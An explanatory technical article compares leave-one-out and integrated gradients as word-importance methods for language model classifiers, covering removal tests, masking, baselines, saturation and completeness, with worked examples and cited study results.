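# Leave-one-out and integrated gradients: how faithfully they show which words a language model used

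## Word-importance scores and what it means for them to be faithful

A word-importance score estimates how much one word of a text mattered to a language model's output. Developers use these scores to check that a model relies on the evidence they intended. Two common methods are leave-one-out (LOO), which hides or deletes one word and runs the model again, and integrated gradients (IG), which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from an empty input to the real one. Methods often give different scores for the same text, and a wrong score can look as convincing as a right one. Researchers therefore want to know how faithful each method is, meaning how well its scores reflect what the model used.

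### From tokens to class probabilities

These scores are simplest to study in a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (768 in the smaller version of BERT). It adds a second list that marks the token's position and a third that marks which of two sentences it belongs to.

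These sums pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version. Each layer mixes information between positions, so the final numbers for a token depend on the words on both sides of it. Every input starts with a special token, [CLS], whose final numbers serve as a summary of the whole text. To classify a review, the model multiplies these numbers by a table of weights, which gives one value per class. The softmax function then turns those values into probabilities that add up to one.

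All of this arithmetic is smooth, so we can calculate how fast the probability of "positive" would change if one number in one embedding rose slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates of change for every number in every embedding. For a text of six tokens, it holds 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers. Researchers take the gradient with respect to embeddings because tokens do not vary smoothly. For example, the vocabulary has no word one hundredth of the way from "dull" to "bright".

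### Masked pretraining, and what fine-tuning does to it

BERT is trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, Devlin and colleagues used text from books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random, and trained the model to recover them from the rest. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a special token, [MASK], replaced 10% with random tokens, and left 10% unchanged, so [MASK] replaced about 12% of all tokens. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained a successor of the same name for longer and on more data. They kept the same task but drew a new random mask each time the model saw a text. Models trained this way are called masked language models.

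The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on complete texts labelled for one task. Devlin and colleagues pointed out that [MASK] never appears at this stage, and they left some of the chosen tokens unmasked in pretraining to reduce the mismatch. The mismatch returns when someone later hides words to see how the output changes, because the classification layer on top of the network was never trained to label texts with hidden words.

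In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) think ordinary fine-tuning probably makes a model forget the mask token. They masked every token in the test texts of RoBERTa classifiers, leaving only the length of the text as information. A classifier that handled masks sensibly should then do at least as well as one that always answers with the most common class, but the ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers did worse. Madsen and colleagues suspect that forgetting was incomplete on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, because its training set is small (7,542 examples).

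Other evidence suggests the loss is milder. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, fine-tuned the larger BERT on a small inference task and then tested how well it still filled in masked words. Runs that learned the task lost only a little of this ability, and the damage was in the top layers, often about 10 of the 24. *BERTnesia* (2021) also warns that fine-tuning on another task can make a model lose some of its skill at filling in masks. The two sets of results are compatible, because a network can remain good at guessing a hidden word while its new classification layer gives poor answers for texts with hidden words, especially when far more than 15% of the text is missing.

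### Importance scores and the two families of methods

An importance score is a number given to each token for one particular output. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) uses the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", from a film review, as an example. The paper's classifier gave a 99.1% probability that the review was positive, and integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" as the most important words. Replacing "beautiful" with a placeholder for unknown words lowered the probability to 97.6%. That drop of 1.5 percentage points is, in effect, a leave-one-out score for "beautiful".

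Leave-one-out is an occlusion method. Occlusion methods remove part of the input and rerun the model, so they need only its outputs. Gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, use the rates of change described above and need access to the inside of the model. Some methods belong to neither group. LIME, for instance, makes many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs.

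Gradient-based methods produce hundreds of numbers for each token, which have to be merged into one score. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared merging by the mean with merging by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). They checked whether scores for an English sentence matched the scores for its translations, reasoning that a faithful method should treat the two alike. For integrated gradients, the average correlation was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the L2 norm, so results for this method can depend heavily on how the numbers are merged.

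The families also measure different things. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know what would happen if the word were removed. The gradient is a good guide to the effect of removal only if the model behaves almost linearly in between, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that. Integrated gradients partly addresses this objection by collecting gradients at many points along the path instead of only at the input.

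### Signed and absolute scores

Suppose a classifier labels the review "superb acting, dull plot" as positive. A signed score shows whether a word supports or opposes that label, so "superb" gets a positive score and "dull" a negative one. An absolute score keeps only the size, so both words may come out as highly important. Signed scores can be made absolute by dropping the minus signs, but the signs can't be recovered from the absolute scores alone. Scores computed with the L2 norm are absolute from the start because the norm is never negative.

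The difference grows when researchers average over many texts. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of automatic dementia detection, reports both averages for each word. The signed average shows whether a word tends to support or oppose a finding of dementia, and the absolute average shows how strong its effect is, regardless of direction. A word that strongly supports the finding in some texts and strongly opposes it in others can have a signed average near zero and a large absolute average.

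In their 2024 paper, Madsen and colleagues complain that most of the literature ignores the distinction between signed and absolute scores, and that readers can often tell which kind a study used only by checking its code. The distinction affects any comparison of methods. Removing the words with the highest signed scores takes away those that support a label and leaves those that oppose it, which can flip the model's answer. Ranking by absolute score removes words from both sides, so their effects partly cancel.

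### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined the faithfulness of an explanation as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model", which became the field's usual definition. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation, and trusts that the explanation shows how the system reached its prediction.

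Human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive because of the director's name. Faithful scores would rank the name highest, and human raters would probably rate these scores poorly. Practical usefulness does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

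They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so every method fails on some input. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

Even that is hard to settle, because the true importances are usually unknown. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already had them would have no reason to compute scores. Comparing methods with one another doesn't show which scores are right. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. They trace much of the disagreement to assumptions built into the methods, such as what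 it means for a word to be absent. Two methods may therefore differ because they measure different things, and agreement may come from a shared mistake. Researchers can create a known answer by planting an artificial clue in the training data, but that answer applies only to the altered model.

### The removal test

Most studies use an indirect check instead. If a ranking is faithful, then removing the tokens at the top of it should damage the output more than removing tokens at random. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of data sets for testing explanations, set out the two measures that later work has mostly followed. Both start from the probability *p* of the class that the model predicted for the whole text:

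- comprehensiveness = *p*(whole text) − *p*(text without the top tokens)
- sufficiency = *p*(whole text) − *p*(top tokens alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the top tokens removed evidence the model used. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the top tokens alone were enough to keep the probability up. In the film-review example, masking the three top words lowered the probability from 99.1% to 71.7%, a comprehensiveness of 27.4 points.

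To decide how many tokens count as "top", DeYoung and colleagues first used the average number that human annotators had highlighted in each data set. They also averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and reported a random ranking for comparison. The table gives these averages for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. The second column measures agreement with the human highlights, which tests plausibility. Attention weights are numbers that the model uses to combine tokens. "Simple gradient" is the gradient at the input, without the path that integrated gradients adds.

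| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Simple gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights agreed best with people, but LIME did better on both removal measures. In the random row, removing words also lowered the probability a little, so a positive comprehensiveness score is meaningful only when compared with the score for random removal.

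The test assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it, and it often fails for language. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either one may not change the model's output, although the model used both. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the further complication that a large language model may answer from knowledge it acquired in training and rely little on the input text.

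### The out-of-distribution problem

A text with its main words removed may be unlike anything in the training data. If the output changes on such an out-of-distribution input, the cause may be the lost information or the strangeness of the input. Hooker and colleagues showed with images that the second effect can be large. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but classifiers retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. For text, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe a hypothetical BERT classifier that learned the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a bare [MASK], which its training examples never contained, so the output depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random values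 that training started from. Every leave-one-out score for that classifier is computed from this arbitrary output. The film-review example may show the same problem. As Crothers and colleagues masked more of the review, the probability of "positive" rose back from 71.7% to 94.8%, by which point only the word "words" was left unmasked. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that sufficiency is also exposed to this problem, because it removes everything except the top tokens.

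In their 2026 paper, Madsen and colleagues include this concern in the definition of faithfulness. Scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input in a stated way (agreement), and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way (validity). An ordinary classifier fails the second condition when a test puts [MASK] into its input. Masked fine-tuning can meet this condition by training the classifier on a mix of complete and randomly masked texts.

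## Leave-one-out: removing one word at a time

Let f(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to one class for the text x. Leave-one-out compares this probability with and without one token:

score of token *i* = f(x) − f(x without token *i*)

The score can be positive or negative, and a positive score means that the token supported the class. Studies usually use the class that the model predicted for the complete text.

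Language researchers mostly credit the method to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), but the idea is older. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces it to a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus on image classifiers.

Li and colleagues used a slightly different formula. They took the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label and averaged it over all test examples that contained the word, so each word got one score for the whole data set. "Masterpiece" had the highest score in two of their three sentiment models. They also used negative scores to find model errors. One review in their data reads "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" and has a negative label. Erasing "revelatory" helped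 the model get it right, which suggests that the model had not captured the role of "but". Later work mostly used the plain difference for a single text.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the review "superb acting but dull plot" a 70% probability of being positive. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Removed token | P(positive) without it | Signed score | Absolute score |
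|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.25 | +0.45 | 0.45 |
| acting | 0.68 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| but | 0.74 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| dull | 0.93 | −0.23 | 0.23 |
| plot | 0.69 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Ranking the words by signed score puts "superb" first and "dull" last, while ranking them by absolute score moves "dull" up to second. The scores for the class "negative" are the same numbers with the signs reversed, because the two probabilities add up to one. With more than two classes, each token's scores still add up to zero across the classes. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) calls this property the class zero-sum axiom.

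Some studies replace the probability *p* with the log-odds, log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Falls from 99% to 98% and from 51% to 50% are both drops of 0.01 in probability, but they are drops of about 1.01 and 0.06 in log-odds. Within one text, ranking words by their signed scores gives the same order on both scales, but rankings by absolute score and averages over many texts can change.

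### Ways of removing a token

The formula leaves open what "without token *i*" means, and researchers have tried several answers.

Deleting a word shifts the later words into earlier positions and often breaks the grammar. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment model that labels all ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a .", which it labels as negative. Many other deletions in a positive text would also change the label to negative, while deletions in a negative text would leave the label unchanged. The scores would then mostly reflect how the model handles bad grammar.

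A placeholder keeps the other words in position. Madsen and colleagues (2024) use [MASK], which their classifiers have learned to handle through masked fine-tuning. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, left [MASK] out of their comparison because ordinary fine-tuning never uses it. They tested the token for unknown words and the padding token, which normally fills short texts up to a fixed length. In their example, a classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun." 97.9% positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowered this to 89.0%, so the comma received a score of 8.9 points even though it carries no sentiment.

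Researchers can also set the token's embedding to zero. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) points out that this approach allows partial removal, because multiplying an embedding by 0.25 shrinks it without changing its direction, whereas a token is either present or absent. The "zero erasure" of Kim and colleagues is a different method that inserts entry zero of the vocabulary, which is the padding token.

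Another option is to leave the token in place but stop the other positions from using it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with BERT by changing its attention mask, which controls which positions can exchange information. The paper warns that this too may produce inputs unlike the training data. Masking also fails on some newer designs. According to *Jevidence* (2026), the Qwen language models contain layers with no attention weights to block, so a hidden token would still influence the output.

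Finally, one can remove the word crudely and correct the model's output afterwards. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that a linear adjustment of the class values before the softmax step was enough to reduce the distortion in its experiments, but cautions that other kinds of model may need more than a linear adjustment.

### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

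Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalization to avoid strange inputs altogether. Instead of leaving a hole, their method averages over the words that could plausibly have stood there:

1. Replace token *i* with [MASK] and let BERT estimate the likelihood of every word in its vocabulary at that position.
2. Drop candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001, since running the classifier on all 30,000 or so would take too long.
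3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and run the classifier on it.
4. Average the classifier's probabilities, weighted by the likelihoods, and use the result as f(x without token *i*).
5. Subtract on the log-odds scale.

In the comma example, the candidate "a" left the probability at 97.7%. The candidate "not" lowered it to 45.7%, but its likelihood was only 0.002, so it hardly affected the average. In 500 explanations of film reviews, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with the padding token.

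Harbecke and Alt developed a very similar method in the same year. They drew 100 replacements per word from BERT and used plain probabilities. Their example is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." When "cold" replaced "forced", the classifier's probability that the review was negative stayed near 1, but "warm" or "beautiful" brought it near 0. The method therefore gave "forced" a high score, while deleting the word or replacing it with the unknown-word token did not. Across three tasks, the correlation between their scores and deletion scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.60. The scores thus depend heavily on how a word is removed, but the paper did not test which scores were more faithful.

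Kim and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing the top-ranked tokens one by one with words suggested by BERT, until 20% of the text had changed, and measuring the area under the curve of the classifier's probability. A smaller area means the probability fell faster, which indicates a better ranking. Input marginalization scored 0.497, compared with 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for the padding token.

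Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced this result but challenged it. They suspected that the test favoured input marginalization because the test and the method both use BERT to replace words. So they added plain deletion to the comparison, and a second version of the test that deletes the top tokens. The table shows their results for BERT classifiers of film reviews and of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Lower values are better.

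| How the score removes a token | Reviews, test deletes | Reviews, test replaces | Pairs, test deletes | Pairs, test replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely words (input marginalization) | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |

Input marginalization was the best method when the test replaced words, but when the test deleted them, it was the worst and deletion was the best. Each test favored the method that removed words the same way the test did, so neither test shows which method is more faithful. Pham and colleagues also retrained classifiers on texts without the top-ranked words, and again found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion.

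They also found that the method itself is flawed because the candidate replacements include the original word. If BERT gives that word a likelihood of *q*, then *q* × f(x) is part of the average, and the score cannot exceed 1 − *q* on the probability scale. For "hot" in "hot air balloons", *q* was 0.9997, which limits the score to 0.0003 however much the classifier relies on the word. The scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights. Predictable words are common. BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the data set.

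Harbecke and Alt could reply that their score measures the information a word adds to its context, and a predictable word adds little. That is reasonable to measure, but it differs from how much the model used the word. If a classifier relied entirely on "hot", the word would still score near zero.

Pham and colleagues doubt that removing a single word calls for input marginalization. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 points on their three data sets, whereas the altered texts that LIME uses, with about half the words missing, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Replacing words with BERT's suggestions did improve LIME slightly in the retraining tests. However, accuracy misses changes in probability that leave the label the same, and leave-one-out scores measure changes in probability. In the comma example, the probability fell by 8.9 points while the label stayed positive.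 The results are therefore evidence against input marginalization as a remedy, but they do not show that deletion is harmless.

### What the method costs

Leave-one-out needs T + 1 runs of the model for a text of T tokens, one on the complete text and one for each removal. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore takes 21 runs, and a review of 300 tokens takes 301. Input marginalization replaces each removal run with one run per candidate replacement. With ten candidates per token, as Pham and colleagues used, the 20-token sentence needs about 200 runs of the classifier and another 20 of BERT.

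Leave-one-out needs no gradients, so *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) can use it to compare different kinds of model with only repeated calls to a prediction service. According to the paper, the method takes too much computation to run on every prediction in daily use, but is well suited to checks before a system goes live.

Several projects approximate the scores for long inputs to large models. *AttriBoT* (2024) reuses calculations shared between runs, uses a smaller model in place of the large one, and removes text in groups to reduce the number of runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) uses a randomized algorithm to estimate all the scores at once, then computes only a few of the most uncertain ones exactly.

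### Clues that appear more than once

The main weakness of leave-one-out is that a clue the text repeats can score near zero, because each score measures the effect of removing one token while all the others are present. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." All three adjectives may look unimportant, although together they decide the result. Longer texts tend to contain more repetition, which may be why deleting one token reduced accuracy least (by 1.1 points) on the data set with the longest texts, at about 299 tokens each.

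In 2016, Li and colleagues went beyond single words by training a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classifier's label. The second model received a reward only when the label changed, and the reward was larger when it removed fewer words. This method finds repeated clues but doesn't rank the words in the set.

### Searching for the best order of removal

Zhou and Shah instead search for a complete ranking. They look for the order of removal that makes the output fall as far and as early as possible. For a text of T tokens, the quantity to maximise is a version of comprehensiveness:

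(1/(T + 1)) × the sum, for *k* = 0 to T, of [f(x) − f(x without the first *k* tokens in the order)]

Trying every order is out of the question. The film-review sentences in their study average 19 words, which can be put in about 10¹⁷ different orders. But each term of the sum depends only on the tokens removed so far, so a program can build an order one token at a time and keep a running total. Beam search does this while keeping only the B most promising orders, where B is the beam size:

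1. Start with the complete text and an empty order.
2. Extend every order in the beam by each token that it has not yet removed.
3. Run the model on each resulting text and add the fall in the output to that order's total.
4. Keep the B orders with the highest totals and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no tokens remain. The best surviving order is the ranking, with the token removed first as the most important.

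The first round is ordinary leave-one-out. Later rounds repeat it on texts that have already lost some tokens, which lets the search find repeated clues. Suppose the review with three adjectives is 99% positive. Removing any one adjective lowers this to 98%, removing "movie" lowers it to 97%, and removing all three adjectives lowers it to 50%. Leave-one-out would rank "movie" first, and a search with a beam of one would also remove it first. A wider beam can keep the orders that begin with an adjective, and their totals overtake the others once the third adjective is removed.

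Madsen and colleagues used this search with a beam size of 10, replacing words with [MASK]. Zhou and Shah deleted words instead and used a beam size of 100. They also subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness, so that the top tokens also had to preserve the output on their own.

The search takes on the order of B × T² runs. With a beam size of 10, a text of 20 tokens needs up to about 1,900 runs and a text of 300 tokens up to about 449,000. The true number is lower because removing the same tokens in a different order leaves the same text. Even so, Madsen and colleagues found the search infeasible for their data sets with long texts.

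Beam search may also discard the best order early. It ranks tokens without measuring how much each one matters, so the first token could matter slightly more than the second or ten times as much. Most of its runs use texts with many tokens missing, so it depends more than leave-one-out does on the model handling such texts sensibly. It also maximises the quantity that removal tests use to judge a ranking, so a high score on those tests is weaker evidence for beam search than for other methods.

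## Integrated gradients: adding up gradients along a path

Leave-one-out has to run the model again for every token. A gradient covers all tokens at once: it takes one ordinary (forward) run and one backward pass through the network. The simplest gradient-based score is the size of the gradient for a token, usually its L2 norm or its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values). This is an absolute score. Input-times-gradient is a signed alternative:

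score of token *i* = (embedding of token *i*) · (gradient for token *i*)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain the idea by analogy with linear models, where people often inspect each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient.

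These scores can disagree sharply. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares them on a film-review sentence containing the token "eastwood", using the same BERT classifier. The L2 norm of the gradient gave this token the highest score in the sentence, input-times-gradient gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing absolute scores with signed ones.

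### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the main weakness of both scores with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so input-times-gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. Both scores suggest that x doesn't matter, although lowering it to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0.

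Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the whole path from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 between the baseline and the input gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

Confident classifiers saturate too. With two classes, the probability *p* comes from a single value, the logit, and the gradient of *p* equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the logit. That factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. It is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the ranking by plain gradient. But the factor varies along a path, so integrated gradients may rank tokens differently for the probability and for the logit. Bastings and colleagues treat the probability and logit versions of the method separately.

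### The integral and the sum

Let x be the list of all the embedding numbers of a text, and b the same list for the baseline. The score for the number at place *j* is:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_j dα

The variable α marks a point on the straight path from the baseline to the real text. The model receives the baseline at α = 0, the real text at α = 1, and numbers halfway between them at α = 0.5. The derivative measures how sensitive the output is to number *j* at each point, and the integral averages this sensitivity over the path. Multiplying the average by the difference x_j − b_j gives the change in output credited to number *j*.

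Nobody can solve this integral by hand for a real network, so programs add up the gradient at *k* evenly spaced points:

IG_j ≈ (x_j − b_j) × (1/k) × the sum, for *s* = 1 to k, of ∂f(b + (s/k)(x − b))/∂x_j

In the saturation example, five steps put the points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps the estimate is 0.96, closer to the exact value of 1.

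### Completeness

The exact scores always add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. The proof takes three steps:

1. Write g(α) = f(b + α(x − b)) for the output along the path, so that g(0) = f(b) and g(1) = f(x).
2. By the chain rule, the slope g′(α) is the sum over all *j* of (x_j − b_j) × ∂f/∂x_j, with each derivative taken at the point α.
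3. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes f(x) − f(b), and the right side becomes the sum of all the IG_j.

Isolated kinks, such as the one in ReLU, do not affect the result.

Developers can use completeness to check whether they have used enough steps. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(b) equals the error of the numerical integration. But errors on individual tokens can cancel, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that each score is accurate. It also doesn't show that the right tokens received the credit, because a method that gave the whole difference to the first token of every text would also be complete.

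*IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a model's output among its layers, avoids the gap by crediting each step with the actual change in output at that step, so its totals are exact with any number of steps. If someone used the same method to score tokens, they could no longer detect that they had used too few steps by checking the total.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues had found that experiments could not tell a bad scoring method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of unnatural test inputs. They therefore began with axioms, properties that any method should have:

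- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a score other than zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however their insides differ.

The plain gradient fails the first axiom, as the saturation example shows. Integrated gradients satisfies it because of completeness. When only one feature differs from the baseline, all the others have a distance of zero, so the whole change in output is assigned to that feature. Integrated gradients also satisfies the second axiom, because gradients depend only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT, a faster method that passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, violates the second axiom. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes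 that scores that violate this axiom may carry information about the architecture.

Other methods also satisfy these two axioms. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy them together with three more requirements: completeness, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores), and a score of zero for any feature that the function ignores. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features with identical roles and values.

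This still leaves room for judgement. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller number along the entire path. Averaging over the two orders in which the features could be switched on gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". The axioms don't guarantee faithfulness either. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near the input.

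### From hundreds of numbers to one score

The way of merging a token's contributions into one score can reverse a ranking, as this invented example with two numbers per token shows.

| Token | Contributions | Sum | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 and −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| B | +0.2 and +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

The sum ranks B first, while both norms rank A first. Only the sum keeps the sign and preserves completeness across tokens. But Zaman and Belinkov found that the mean, which ranks tokens exactly as the sum does, was much less consistent across translations than the L2 norm. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) rank tokens by L2 norm and check completeness with the sum.

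Madsen and colleagues (2024) instead represent each token as a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary, all zero except the token's own. Multiplying this list by its gradient, entry by entry, leaves at most one nonzero number, so with input-times-gradient no further merging is needed to get one score per token.

### What the baseline makes the score measure

Completeness also shows why the baseline matters: the scores divide up f(x) − f(b), so a different baseline means a different quantity to explain.

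| Baseline | What the score compares the word with | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | No word content at all | No real text looks like this |
| Padding tokens | Filler that the model normally ignores | Training gives the embedding no clear meaning |
| [MASK] tokens | An unknown word in the same place | Ordinary fine-tuning never uses it |
| Other texts | Whatever those texts have in the same place | The pairing of words is arbitrary |

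Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, because the scores then add up to roughly the output itself. For text they chose zero embeddings. These are not a valid input, but the paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the extreme case of an unimportant word.

In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) prefers [MASK] to padding as the baseline. The padding embedding is untrained, so it might lie close to some meaningful word. Pretraining uses [MASK] in place of all kinds of words, which should leave its embedding about equally far from each. Enguehard tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), each fine-tuned on three sets of film reviews. Switching from padding to [MASK] raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients in all nine combinations of model and review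 set. The largest rise was from 0.186 to 0.534, for DistilBERT on the set with the longest reviews.

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) studied a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. They kept the special tokens at the start and end unchanged and replaced the rest with zero, padding, [MASK] or average embeddings. The differences were small, but contrary to the earlier result, [MASK] consistently scored worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They chose zero embeddings, partly because these gave outputs closer to zero.

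The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither trained its classifiers to handle masked texts, so an input full of [MASK] tokens may have been meaningless to some of them. A removal test may also favour the baseline that most resembles the test's way of hiding words. Together, the results do not support a general rule for choosing a baseline for ordinary classifiers. The case for [MASK] is stronger for models trained to treat it as missing information, such as the language model Madsen and colleagues built in 2026.

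Other recent work uses real texts as baselines. To explain the uncertainty of two language models answering medical exam questions, Achara and colleagues used Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines and random points on the paths. Their baselines were other exam questions, cut or padded to the same length. Cutting or padding a baseline can change the model's output for it, and the completeness check does not detect this because the scores still add up to the altered difference in output. Arora and colleagues score a model's internal parts, using a second prompt with a different answer as the baseline. Their scores show which parts distinguish the two prompts, and anything both prompts share gets little or no credit.

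### Paths that stay near real words

A path between two embeddings passes through points that don't correspond to any word. The network never received such points in training, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles real text.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays closer to the vocabulary. For each word, their method works from the word back to the baseline:

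1. List the vocabulary words nearest to the current word and choose one as an anchor.
2. Adjust the anchor's embedding so that every number lies between the word's value and the baseline's value. The adjusted embedding is the next point on the path.
3. Continue from the anchor until the path has the required number of points.

One version picks the anchor that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the anchor with the most numbers already in range. Sanyal and Ren used padding as the baseline and tested the same three kinds of model and three sets of reviews that Enguehard later used. They reported better results than integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods in eight of the nine cases. For DistilBERT on short review sentences, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310.

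Closeness to real words may not have caused the gain. Across the nine cases, the correlation between distance from real words and the score on one removal measure ranged from 1.00 to −0.68. Anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary also gave about 90% of the improvement on DistilBERT's long reviews. The choice of baseline mattered more than the shape of the path. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with [MASK] as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than the discretized version in all nine cases.

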